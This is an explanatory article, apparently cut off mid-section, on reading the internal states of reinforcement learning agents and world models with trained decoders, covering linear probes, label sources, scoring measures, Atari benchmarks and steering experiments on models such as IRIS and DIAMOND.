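# Reading the internal states of reinforcement learning agents with trained decoders

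## Agents, latent states and trained decoders

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, and chooses an action, such as moving forward. It also occasionally receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed, and training adjusts that rule to maximize the total reward. In most agents today the policy is a neural network, which computes hundreds or thousands of intermediate numbers that people can't interpret just by looking at them. A trained decoder is a second, usually much smaller network that translates those numbers into a statement about the world, such as where an object is. It learns to do this from examples with known answers.

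A simple example is an agent in a room with a red cube. The agent sees through a forward-facing camera and earns a point each time it touches the cube, which starts every episode (every fresh run) in a new place. *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering* (Das, Carnevale and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar room, filled with objects drawn from 50 shapes and ten colours. The agent there earned a point the first time it visited each object. At each step it observed a colour image of 96 by 72 pixels, or about 20,000 numbers.

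Training usually maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards, $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t]$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a number just below 1 that makes a reward now count slightly more than the same reward later. The objective has no terms for cubes, positions or colours. The agent learns about the cube because that helps it earn reward, or because an additional training task, such as predicting the next image, requires it.

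The agent's camera shows only part of the room, a condition called partial observability. When the agent turns its back on the cube, the cube leaves the image, and an agent that chose its actions from the current image alone would have to search for it again. *Neural Predictive Belief Representations* (Guo, Azar and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard formal account. The world has a true state, and the agent receives an observation that reveals some of it. The agent can rely only on its history, which is the sequence of past observations and actions. An ideal agent would summarize this history as a belief state, the probability of each possible state of the world given that history.

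Real agents carry a learned summary instead, the latent state. In the notation of Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022), in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, the agent holds a latent state $m_t$ at step $t$, and when the next observation $x_{t+1}$ arrives it computes

$$m_{t+1} = f(x_{t+1}, m_t), \qquad \pi_t = h(m_t).$$

The function $f$ updates the summary $m_t$, and $h$ turns it into the policy's output $\pi_t$, a probability for each available action. In a recurrent network, $m_t$ is a vector of fixed length that the agent overwrites at every step, while in a transformer it can be a growing array of encoded past observations. In both cases, the cube behind the agent can influence the next action only through $m_t$.

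The scheme does not determine what any single number in $m_t$ stands for, and a person could not work it out from the list of numbers alone. Swapping the 17th and 42nd numbers everywhere, with the matching swap in the weights of $f$ and $h$, leaves the agent's behavior unchanged. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, note that two separately trained copies of one model may assign entirely different roles to their neurons. Sometimes a single neuron does have a clear role. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained agents to play Capture the Flag in the video game Quake III Arena and found one neuron that was active if and only if a teammate held the flag. But the agent already had this information after about 45,000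 games, spread over many neurons, and the single-neuron response appeared only at around 200,000 games.

### Building a decoder

A decoder is a function $g$ that takes the latent state and returns a prediction $z_t$ of some stated fact, or more generally a probability distribution over its possible values, $g: m_t \to q(z_t)$. "Probe" is another word for the same device. For the red cube the fact might be its position on the floor, $p_t$, in two coordinates. The simplest decoder, a linear probe, takes a weighted sum of the latent state's numbers for each coordinate:

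$$\hat p_t = W m_t + b.$$

If $m_t$ has 256 numbers, $W$ has 512 weights and $b$ has two more. To find them, the experimenter runs the agent and records $m_t$ at many moments, each with its ground-truth label, the cube's true position $p_t$. The experimenter then chooses $W$ and $b$ to minimise the squared distance between $\hat p_t$ and $p_t$, averaged over the recorded pairs. For a fact with a few possible values, such as which corner the cube is in, the decoder is $\operatorname{softmax}(W m_t + b)$, where softmax turns the sums into probabilities that add up to one, and the fitting penalises low probability on the true corner. Both fitting problems are convex, so the fitting cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best solution. The experimenter tests the decoder on episodes not used for fitting, because neighbouring frames in an episode are nearly identical.

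Current practice still follows this recipe, at larger scale. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) feeds recorded observations from robot runs through a robot policy and stores the activations of every layer of the transformer, because it is not obvious beforehand which layer is best to read. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) fits its probes on about 1.2 million pairs of latent state and simulator state. At each point of an eight-block transformer, it fits one linear probe and one small nonlinear probe with one hidden layer of 128 units. These transformers are world models, which are networks trained to predict how an environment will change, but the same decoders work on them as on agents.

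The meaning of a good score also depends on whether training the decoder can change the agent. Neural networks learn by gradients. The training procedure computes how the error would change with each weight and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The decoder's error depends on $W$ and $b$, but also on $m_t$, and through $m_t$ on the agent's weights. Unless the gradient is stopped, the procedure would also alter the agent to make $m_t$ easier to decode. A good readout of the cube would then prove little, since the decoder's own training might have put the information about the cube into $m_t$. Stopping the gradient at $m_t$ prevents this by treating the latent state as a fixed input. Alain and Bengio did this with a single software instruction, and compared their probes to thermometers because they measure the network without changing it. Guo and colleagues and Das and colleagues stopped the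 gradient too. Fitting the decoder after the agent's training is over, with the agent's weights fixed, also keeps the decoder from influencing the agent.

Training some published decoders also changes the agent. Roy and colleagues observe that researchers often let the decoder's gradient flow into the agent on purpose, because learning to predict facts about the world can improve the agent's representation. If the cube's position can then be decoded, the result shows that the agent can represent it when trained to, but not that it would have done so without that training.

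### Where the labels come from

Labels for an agent in a simulated room take almost no work to obtain, because the simulator has to store the cube's position in order to draw it. Jaderberg and colleagues took 200 yes-or-no facts from the game engine at each moment, including whether the agent had the flag and whether it had recently seen its teammate. Labels are harder to get from older games. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019) identified and verified the important variables for 22 games by examining the console's 128 bytes of memory, where the original programmers had stored the locations of objects, the clock and the current room.

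Some labels depend on what happens later in the recording. For example, labelling whether the agent will touch the cube within ten seconds requires checking the next ten seconds. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) used such labels to train decoders on OpenAI's agents for the team game Dota 2, to predict future kills and deaths, the places each character would reach and the buildings it would attack.

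Another program can supply the labels. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess system, learned only from games against itself, so its training data contained no human chess concepts. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) took these concepts from the evaluation functions of existing chess engines, which compute features ranging from the presence of a passed pawn to an overall score for the position. Experimenters can also set the fact to be decoded themselves. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), which probes frozen robot policies, keeps the scene the same and changes the instruction from picking up the ketchup to picking up the milk, so the label becomes "milk".

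When none of this is available, people have to label what they see by hand. *LICORICE* (2024) aims to reduce the amount of labelling needed for agents that learn labelled concepts during training. In some environments it replaces the human annotator with a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images. Those labels are cheaper, but the decoder will learn the labelling model's mistakes as well as its correct answers.

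### From neurons to networks

Neuroscientists were decoding neural activity long before there were deep networks to decode. *The neural decoding toolbox* defines population decoding as using a classifier to predict, from the pattern of activity across many neurons, which experimental condition was present on a given trial. Das and colleagues trace the method back to work on neural populations by Georgopoulos and colleagues in 1986. In a recent example, *Neural geometry from mixed sensorimotor selectivity for predictive sensorimotor control* used a classifier to predict which of eight directions a monkey would reach in, based on 95 neurons in its motor cortex over 772 successful trials. Before the movement began, the classifier was right about 80% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. *Dynamical latent state computation in the male macaque posterior parietal cortex* trained linear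 decoders to recover a monkey's own position in space, which the animal had to keep track of to succeed at its task.

Alain and Bengio applied linear probes to image classifiers in 2016. They attached probes to successive layers of a trained network and trained each one to identify the object in the picture. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, the error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer they probed. They also noted that a probe could test whether any part of a model contained information about any factor, including factors unrelated to the network's own task. By 2018, Guo and colleagues and Jaderberg and colleagues were running such tests on agents. An artificial network is much easier to study than a monkey's brain, since the experimenter can record every value without noise and run the same agent again from the same starting point.

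### What "interpretable" means here

A decoder makes a latent state interpretable in one particular sense: it translates the vector into a claim that a person can check. "The cube is two metres ahead and forty centimetres to the left" is such a claim, and a tape measure would settle it. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) accordingly reports its probes' errors in centimetres for positions and degrees for angles. (For an angle it predicts the cosine and the sine separately, which avoids treating 359 degrees and 1 degree as far apart.)

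The translation adds no information about the cube, because everything $m_t$ contains about it came from the history, and no later computation can increase it. The decoder makes that information easier for people to read. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference by printing a photograph of a lion beside its raw bytes, which contain at least as much information but are much harder for a person to interpret. The person who supplies the labels also determines what the decoder can report. A decoder trained on positions will report only positions, whatever else the latent state may hold.

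In work on generative models, "decoder" often means a network that reconstructs an image from a latent vector. The image is easy to look at, but a viewer still has to find an object such as a cube in it and judge its position. Reconstructing images also takes a lot of computation, and some recent agents do without it. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (Barbeau, Roy and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that turns a written instruction into a series of intermediate goals, each a latent vector. The agent plans towards these goals without producing an image.

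Saliency maps colour the parts of the input that most influenced the output. A map might highlight the red cube, but the viewer would have to decide whether this meant "goal", "obstacle" or merely "bright". Once the cube is behind the camera, a map of the current image can't show it. Saliency maps may also be unreliable. McGrath and colleagues cite a finding that the maps from a trained and an untrained network could look the same.

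Another approach is to look for structure in the network without using any labels. McGrath and colleagues also did this, splitting AlphaZero's activations into a small number of recurring factors and then examining what each responded to. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) found neurons inside a robot policy that represent recognisable concepts such as "slow", and showed that the concept had a causal effect on the robot's movements. This approach can reveal things nobody thought to label, but a person names each feature after examining it, and there is no recorded answer to score that judgement against.

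The most confusing overlap in terminology is with reinforcement learning theory, where "decoder" and "latent state" both mean something else. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Block MDPs*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2022) study problems in which a small set of hidden environment states generates a huge variety of observations, and each observation could have come from only one state. Here the latent state belongs to the environment, and the decoder maps each observation to the state that produced it. The agent learns the decoder without labels in order to act well, and nobody needs to read its output. The assumption that each observation identifies a single state rules out the case of the cube behind the agent's back, where identical views of a bare wall could come from different states.

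### Three questions about the red cube

Is the cube's position in the latent state? Jaderberg and colleagues said that an agent has "knowledge" of a yes-or-no fact if logistic regression, the linear probe for such facts, predicts it accurately from the agent's internal state. That is a generous use of the word. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) claims only that a fact is linearly recoverable, "and nothing more", and it subtracts what a decoder could score without consulting the latent state at all. Its measure is

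$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{acc} - \text{maj}}{1 - \text{maj}},$$

where acc is the probe's accuracy on held-out data and maj is the accuracy of always giving the commonest answer. If the cube lies in the left half of the room 70% of the time, a probe that is right 85% of the time has a recovery of 0.5, which is a good deal less impressive than 85%.

A decoder reads $m_t$, but the agent's action does not pass through the decoder. Roy and colleagues therefore hold that ordinary decoders lack faithfulness, because they can show that information is present but not whether behaviour depends on it. In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026), linear probes explained 89 to 90% of the variance in the simulator state across four world models, while success at a pushing task ranged from 49% to 93%, so the gap between the best and worst models was not due to whether a probe could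 recover the state.

Labels are easy to get from a simulator, and 1.2 million pairs are an ordinary quantity. A person who needed five seconds to mark the cube in each image would take about 1,700 hours to label that many. Much smaller sets can be enough when the claim is coarse, as the monkey's 772 trials and eight directions suggest, but decoding a position to the nearest centimetre is harder than choosing among eight directions.

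## Reading object positions and game variables from a frozen agent

Breakout, the Atari game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, is convenient for testing a decoder. The game's memory holds exact values for the ball's position, the paddle's position and the score, and a person can check a decoded value by looking at the screen. Suppose an experimenter wants to read the ball's horizontal position from a network that has finished training on the game. The experimenter freezes the network's weights and trains only the decoder.

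### Recording, splitting and fitting

The probe can learn only from situations that come up in the recordings, so the choice of player matters. A player that loses the ball within seconds supplies few examples of a half-demolished wall. For three simple control tasks, *Understanding the limits of latent world models* used random actions that drift smoothly over time to cover a wide range of positions and speeds. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* recorded both random players and agents trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The trained agents took a random action on about a fifth of their steps, which made their episodes more varied.

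The experimenter stores each latent state with its label, as in the red-cube example. A deep network computes a new vector at every layer, and the experimenter can store them all in one pass through the recordings. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* rescales each number to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the training data. This helps because a number that varies over a tiny range would otherwise need a huge weight, which the usual fitting methods discourage.

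Training and test data must be split by whole episodes. In Breakout, the pattern of missing bricks nearly identifies the episode, so a probe trained on some of an episode's frames has an unfair advantage on the rest. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* recorded 1,000 episodes of 100 steps each and kept a fifth of them for testing. A separate validation set of episodes lets the experimenter choose settings without using the test data.

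For a quantity such as a position, the usual linear probe is ridge regression. Let $m_i$ be the $i$-th stored latent state and $y_i$ its ground-truth label. Ridge regression chooses the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ that solve

$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i - w^\top m_i - b\right)^2 + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

The sum penalises errors and the last term penalises large weights, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. At $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary least squares, which can reproduce every training label exactly when the latent state has more numbers than there are frames, and still fail on new episodes. For a fact with a fixed set of values, such as the number of lives left, the equivalent is logistic regression:

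$$\min_{W,\,b}\ -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_{y_i}(m_i) + \lambda\lVert W\rVert^2, \qquad q(m) = \operatorname{softmax}(Wm + b),$$

where $q_{y_i}(m_i)$ is the probability that the probe gives to the true value.

A latent state with only two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, is enough to show the whole calculation. Suppose the training data consist of four frames. The latent states are (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), and the ball's positions are 1, 2, 5 and 6. Raising $h_1$ by one adds 1 to the position and raising $h_2$ by one adds 4, so least squares finds

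$$\hat y = 1 + h_1 + 4h_2$$

and fits all four frames without error. Three held-out frames then test it:

| Held-out latent state | Predicted position | True position | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| (3, 0) | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| (4, 0) | 5 | 5 | 0 |

With $\lambda = 1$, the same four frames give much smaller weights, 0.5 and 2, and the held-out predictions become 5.25, 3.75 and 4.25. This modest penalty has such a large effect only because there are so few frames. If each training frame appeared 2,500 times, the weights would be 0.9996 and 3.998.

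The experimenter repeats the fit for every layer and plots the scores in layer order. The curve shows where in the network the fact is easiest to read. An experimenter who reports only the best layer should choose it using the validation episodes, since the highest of many test scores is partly luck.

### Scoring the probe

The standard score for a quantity is R-squared,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2},$$

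where both sums run over the held-out frames and $\bar y$ is the mean of their true values. In the worked example the squared errors add up to 1. The true positions 7, 3 and 5 have mean 5, and their squared distances from it add up to 8, so $R^2 = 1 - 1/8 = 0.875$. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always answers 5 scores 0. The score can also fall below 0, which happens more easily than it sounds. A probe that ignored the latent state and always answered 3.5, the average position in the training data, would score −0.84.

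Correlation is a less strict measure, because errors of offset and scale don't lower it. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) reports both correlation and mean squared error for probes on Push-T, a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block towards a target. A linear probe on one of the comparison models, DINO-WM, a world model built on a pretrained image network, predicted the agent's location with a correlation of 0.977 and a mean squared error of 1.888. The other entries suggest that the targets were scaled to a variance of about 1. On that scale the $R^2$ would be about −0.9, which means the predictions were badly wrong even though they rose and fell with the true location.

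For facts with a fixed set of values, accuracy is easy to understand but can be flattering. Suppose that a game character holds a key in 10 frames out of 100. A probe that always answers "no key" is right 90% of the time. Macro F1 exposes it by scoring each value separately. For each value $c$, precision $P_c$ is the share of the probe's $c$ answers that are correct, recall $R_c$ is the share of true $c$ frames that the probe finds, and

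$$F1_c = \frac{2P_cR_c}{P_c + R_c}, \qquad \text{macro F1} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}F1_c ,$$

where $K$ is the number of possible values. The constant probe gets 0.95 for "no key" and 0 for "key", so its macro F1 is 0.47. The recovery measure from the red-cube example, which is the share of headroom above the majority class, puts it at exactly 0. A better probe that finds five of the ten key frames, with one false alarm, raises accuracy only from 0.90 to 0.94. Its share of headroom is 0.40 and its macro F1 is 0.80.

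### Twenty-two Atari games

The largest early test of this kind was the Atari Annotated RAM Interface, which Anand, Racah and colleagues introduced in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* in 2019. They used commented code that hobbyists had published for many games to work out which bytes of the console's memory held which variables, then wrote a wrapper that gives the labels for every frame. The interface covers 22 games and about 300 variables. Some are coordinates of the player's character, small objects such as balls and missiles, or other things such as the ghosts in Ms. Pacman. The rest are display variables, including scores, clocks and lives, and miscellaneous facts such as whether each brick in Breakout is still there.

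They wanted to compare ways of training an image encoder without labels. Each encoder turned a frame into 256 numbers. They then froze it and trained one linear classifier per variable on 35,000 frames, with 5,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. They left out variables that hardly changed and removed frames that appeared in both the training and test sets. Each variable was one byte, so its classifier chose among 256 classes. This is a strict test for positions, because when the true value is 100, an answer of 101 is scored the same as an answer of 5.

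The table gives their averages over all games for frames recorded from random players. The headroom column is calculated here from the average accuracies.

| Encoder | Accuracy | Share of headroom | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (always the commonest value) | 0.24 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Untrained network | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Variational autoencoder (compresses and redraws the frame) | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
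| Next-frame prediction in pixels | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Contrastive predictive coding | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| ST-DIM | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Trained on the labels themselves | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The paper introduced ST-DIM, which trains the encoder to recognise which image patches come from the next moment of the same game and which come from another moment. Contrastive predictive coding is similar but compares summaries of whole frames. In the last row, the encoder and classifier were trained together on the labels, so the encoder was not frozen, and the result serves as a rough upper limit.

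The untrained network, whose weights are random, outscored an encoder trained to reconstruct the frames. A convolutional network with random weights preserves much of the picture's layout, and a linear classifier can extract a good deal of information from it. A score of 0.44 on this benchmark is therefore not evidence that a network learned anything from training.

Small objects were the hardest to read. For balls and missiles, the F1 score was 0.19 for the untrained network, 0.18 for the variational autoencoder, 0.51 for ST-DIM and only 0.66 with training on the labels. ST-DIM reached 0.87 for scores and clocks. Anand and colleagues suggest that leaving out a ball a few pixels wide adds little to the error of an encoder trained to redraw the frame. Contrastive methods have a different weakness, which appears in Boxing, where an encoder can match moments of the game using only the on-screen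 countdown clock. With contrastive predictive coding, the F1 score was 0.79 for the clock but 0.19 for the player's horizontal position.

In an appendix, Anand and colleagues also probed actual agents, trained with PPO for 50 million steps. The agents' average F1 score was 0.27, against 0.38 for the untrained network on the same recordings. The oddest result was in Pong, where the agent won with the maximum score of 21 points, yet the F1 score for its latent state was 0.09, about the same as the untrained network's 0.10. The agent must have had some information about the ball, and its policy was a single linear layer on top of the features that the probes read. But moving a paddle requires only a rough idea of whether the ball is above or below it, while the probes had to predict the exact byte value. Anand and colleagues reasonably call these results preliminary. They show that exact coordinates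 are hard to read linearly from this layer of these agents, but they don't show that the agents ignore the ball.

Later work raised the benchmark's scores modestly. In *State Representation Learning Using an Unbalanced Atlas* (2023), Meng, Goodwin and colleagues reached a mean F1 of 0.75 on 19 of the games with a method called DIM-UA. On the same games, ST-DIM averaged 0.72 and training on the labels averaged 0.84. When they increased ST-DIM's output from 256 numbers to 16,384, its average fell to 0.70. The whole drop came from Freeway, where the score fell from 0.81 to 0.30 and varied widely between runs. *Maximum Manifold Capacity Representations in State Representation Learning* (2024) still called DIM-UA the state of the art.

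The scores also fall when parts of the frames are hidden. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Partially Observable Atari Games* (Meng, Goodwin and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 20 games by covering 40% of each frame with random noise. ST-DIM's mean F1 fell from 0.70 to 0.34, and training on the labels did no better, at 0.33. Hiding parts of the frames while training the encoder brought the score back up to 0.64.

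### Ball, paddle and score in two world models

In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) used the memory labels for Breakout and Pong to apply the full procedure to two recent world models, IRIS and DIAMOND. Both learn to imitate a game so that an agent can practise inside the imitation. IRIS compresses each 64-by-64-pixel image into 16 tokens on a four-by-four grid, each one of 512 codes. A ten-layer transformer then predicts the tokens of the next image. DIAMOND produces the next image by diffusion, starting from noise and removing it in stages. Its network shrinks the image to a narrow bottleneck and then enlarges it again, with skip connections that carry detail directly from the shrinking half to the enlarging half.

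Zhang stored 10,000 frames per game and fitted two probes to every layer, a ridge regression with $\lambda = 1$ and a small neural network (MLP). The scores come from five-fold cross-validation, which fits the probe on four fifths of the frames, scores it on the remaining fifth and averages over the five splits. Zhang does not mention keeping each episode within one fold. If frames from the same episode were spread across folds, the scores are somewhat too high.

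The controls were probes on raw pixels, probes on a model with random weights, and probes trained on shuffled labels. The $R^2$ values for Breakout, at each model's best layer, were as follows.

| Source of the numbers | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Random weights | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |
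| IRIS, linear probe | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, MLP probe | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, MLP probe | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The near-perfect results for the paddle and the game score provide almost no information about the world models, because a linear probe does equally well on the image itself. A linear probe on pixels multiplies each pixel's brightness by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The paddle always slides along the same row, with the same width and colour and nothing else in its way. If the weights in that row increase steadily from left to right, the sum increases steadily as the paddle moves right. The probe can read the game score in a similar way, since each broken brick leaves a dark gap and is worth a fixed number of points.

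The ball is much harder to read from the pixels. It covers about one pixel and can be almost anywhere on the screen, so the probe has to learn a separate weight for thousands of pixels. With about 8,000 training frames and 4,096 pixels, the ball appears at a typical pixel only a couple of times. In the upper part of the screen, a bright pixel may also be a brick. The colour image contains 12,288 numbers, more than there are training frames, so the probe can fit the training labels using accidental patterns in the bricks. It can then predict worse than a constant would on new frames.

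This explanation also limits what the ball scores prove. By a standard approximation, a linear probe with 256 inputs and 8,000 training frames would score only about −0.03 on shuffled labels. The actual score of −0.5 suggests that the probes had thousands of inputs, and with that many inputs a negative score can result from too few frames as easily as from missing information. The ball is visible on the screen, so the pixels do contain its position. IRIS and DIAMOND represent that position in a form that a linear probe can learn to read from 8,000 examples.

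The ball's position is not especially precise either. If the ball spent equal time at every horizontal position, an $R^2$ of 0.85 would mean a typical error of about 11% of the screen's width, or seven of the 64 pixel columns. The vertical score of 0.58 would similarly mean an error of about 19% of the vertical range. Both models did much better in Pong, where there are no bricks. The linear probe scored 0.97 for the ball on IRIS and 0.98 on DIAMOND, while the MLP probe scored 0.995 and 0.99.

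The scores at each layer show where the ball's position becomes readable in each network. In IRIS, the probe for horizontal position already scored 0.83 at the image tokenizer and stayed between 0.84 and 0.85 across the ten transformer layers. In DIAMOND, the linear probe scored as low as −1.45 in the early layers, rose to 0.78 at the last downsampling stage and 0.81 at the bottleneck, then fell again. At one of the later stages, the linear probe scored −0.27 and the MLP probe 0.91. In Pong, the linear probe scored 0.95 at that same stage, so the pattern across layers also depends on the game.

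Zhang concludes that both models represent the game approximately linearly, because the two kinds of probe differ little in their scores. (Zhang calls this difference a "selectivity gap", although selectivity usually means the real score minus the score on a made-up fact.) The conclusion fits IRIS well, as it does DIAMOND's bottleneck, where the gap was 0.04. It does not fit DIAMOND's later layers, which produced its best MLP score.

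A low linear probe score alone does not show that information is missing. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* demonstrates this by scrambling the true state of a simple simulated system with an invertible nonlinear function. The linear probe's score dropped, but the nonlinear probe still scored 1. In practice, decoding angles often requires a nonlinear probe. In the Push-T experiments of Maes and colleagues, the squared error for the block's angle in their own model was 0.187 with a linear probe and 0.021 with an MLP. The linear probe's error for the block's location was only 0.029.

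Zhang's probes also leave out motion, because they decode positions from a single frame. Predicting a ball's flight requires its velocity, which no single image contains. In *Understanding the limits of latent world models*, probes on three recent world models decoded positions with errors of 0 to 7% in most conditions, where 100% is the error of a probe trained on shuffled labels. Velocity errors ranged from 3 to 22%. When two of the models received one frame at a time instead of three, the velocity error rose to about 130% on CartPole, where the task is to swing up and balance a pole on a cart.

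### Pushing the latent state along the probe's direction

A good score shows that the ball's position is readable, and Zhang went on to test whether IRIS uses it. The weights $w$ of a linear probe define a direction in the space of latent states. Zhang rescaled this direction to length 1, giving $\hat w$, and shifted the latent state at the fifth transformer layer along it:

$$m' = m + \alpha\hat w .$$

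The rest of the network then computed its prediction from $m'$, and Zhang used the KL divergence to measure how much the predicted probabilities of the next tokens had changed. This divergence is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they move apart. It increased with the size of the push, and the correlation was 0.97 for the ball's horizontal position, for its vertical position and for the paddle. At $\alpha = 40$ the divergence was 0.033 for the paddle and 0.002 for the ball. Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations and relies more on the paddle than on the ball.

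The experiment does not support that much, because Zhang reports no comparison with a random direction. The divergence is 0 when there is no push, and a network's output usually changes more the further its internal state moves in any direction. We should therefore expect a high correlation between push and change even for a direction unrelated to the game. Pushes of the same length in many random directions would show how much change to expect by default. Without them, we cannot tell whether 0.033 is large or whether 0.002 is below average.

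The divergence also measures only how much the prediction changed, not what changed. If the direction stood for the ball's position, pushing along it should move the ball in the predicted image by roughly the distance the probe reports. Zhang's test would count a flicker in the score display just the same. The effect for the ball is also tiny. A divergence of 0.002 is about that between a fair coin and one that lands heads 53% of the time. For the paddle, the equivalent coin lands heads about 63% of the time.

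In another experiment, Zhang replaced each of the 16 image tokens in turn with zeros, an average token or a random token. The most important token in Breakout covered the corner with the score and some of the bricks. Replacing it gave a divergence above 1 and changed about half of the predicted tokens. The ranking of the tokens was almost the same for all three replacements, which makes it a more robust result than the steering test. The disruption also correlated with a token's distance from the ball, at about 0.56 in Breakout and 0.13 in Pong. Zhang also examined the transformer's 40 attention heads, which select the tokens to draw information from. Some heads concentrated on particular regions of the screen, but this does not show what they do with the information they draw from there.

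A linear probe alone may not show which physical parameters a model's forecasts depend on. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026) tested every frozen model for both whether a linear probe could read a parameter and whether the forecasts depended on it. Some parameters were readable but did not affect the forecasts, while others affected the forecasts but were not linearly readable.

### Drawing the decoded state

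Decoded coordinates are hard to picture, so an experimenter can load them into a simulator in place of the true values and render the scene. In *Representation World Model*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this for four tasks, including Push-T and a robot arm moving a cube. They froze their encoder, trained a small nonlinear probe to predict the positions in the simulator from one latent state, and checked the probe's $R^2$ on held-out episodes before rendering the scenes.

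Yuan and colleagues also drew situations that the encoder never observed. The method plans by following a straight line in latent space from the current state to the goal and working out the actions that lead from each point to the next. They applied the probe to points along this line, although they had trained it only on latent states from real images. In the drawings, objects move gradually from the start to the goal. This is weak evidence by itself, since a linear probe would produce gradual movement along any straight line, and a small nonlinear one probably would too. The $R^2$ on the intermediate points is more convincing because it was close to the score on real latent states, which means the decoded objects were roughly where the recorded ones had been.

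A simulator draws a wrong position as sharply as a right one and fills in whatever the probe did not decode. Maes and colleagues instead trained a network, after the world model's own training had finished, to redraw the image directly from the 192 numbers of the latent state. When they applied it to predicted futures of the cube task, the overall scene was recognisable but details such as the angle of the robot's gripper were partly lost. These pictures give a more accurate impression of what is missing, but it is harder to read an exact position from them.

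Decoding predicted futures can also reveal errors that decoding the present does not. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* gave three world models the start of a CartPole episode and the recorded actions, then had them predict the later latent states without further images. A frozen probe decoded a pole angle from each prediction. The decoded angles diverged from the true ones within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds of simulated time. In a separate test, a planner received the system's exact state but planned with a noisy model of its dynamics. The planner's reward fell even though the probes' $R^2$ stayed at 1.

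## Telling what the agent represents from what the decoder works out

Anyone who knows the rules of chess can tell from the board whether a queen is under attack. Suppose a decoder predicts this from a chess agent's latent state and is right 95% of the time. The agent may have worked out the threat and stored the result. Or the latent state may be little more than a copy of the board, and the decoder may have learned to spot threats itself.

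In a fully visible game, every fact about the position is a function of the observation. A powerful enough decoder, given enough labelled examples, can learn that function from any latent state that preserves the observation. The decoder can then succeed even if the agent never computed the fact, so high accuracy alone does not show that the agent represents it. Hewitt and Liang (2019) raised this problem for language models in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang prefer to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

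### What a layer can and cannot add

Information theory makes the problem look worse. The mutual information $I(m; y)$ is the number of bits by which knowing the latent state $m$ reduces uncertainty about the fact $y$, on average. The agent computes $m$ from its input $x$ (for an agent with memory, the whole history), and the data processing inequality then guarantees that

$$I(m; y) \le I(x; y).$$

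The same holds from each layer to the next, so a network can lose information about a fact but never add any. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) point out in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that the latent state often has as much information as the input. If no two inputs produce the same latent state, the input can in principle be recovered from that state, so no information is lost. By this measure, a network with random weights that gives every board a different latent state has as much information about the best move as a world champion program.

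Later layers can still make a fact easier to read. Take the colour of the square a bishop stands on. If we number the files and the ranks from 1 to 8, a square is light when exactly one of its two numbers is odd. Suppose a layer stores only $a$, which is 1 if the file is odd, and $b$, which is 1 if the rank is odd. No weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ separates light squares from dark ones. If the next layer also stores the product $ab$, then

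$$a + b - 2ab$$

is 1 on every light square and 0 on every dark one. The two layers contain the same information about the colour, but a linear probe can read it only from the later one. The format of the input matters too. AlphaZero's input has a separate number for each square a bishop might occupy, so a weighted sum can read the colour from the input directly.

### Limiting the decoder and adding baselines

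The oldest remedy is a linear probe, which cannot compute products like $ab$ and so can only read them if the agent has already computed them. Such a probe can fail to decode a fact even when the observations fully determine it. *When Does Reward Teach State?* trained agents that see a string of 0s and 1s, choose some of the symbols themselves, and earn a reward if the number of 1s ends up even. A recurrent network trained directly on the right answers tracked whether the number of 1s was even perfectly. But when the same kind of network learned from reward with a weak algorithm, a linear probe beat always guessing the most common answer by only 1 or 2 percentage points. With a stronger algorithm, PPO, the margin was 13 to 20 points, compared with about 46 for the network trained on the answers. A decoder powerful enough to count the 1s itself might have hidden these differences.

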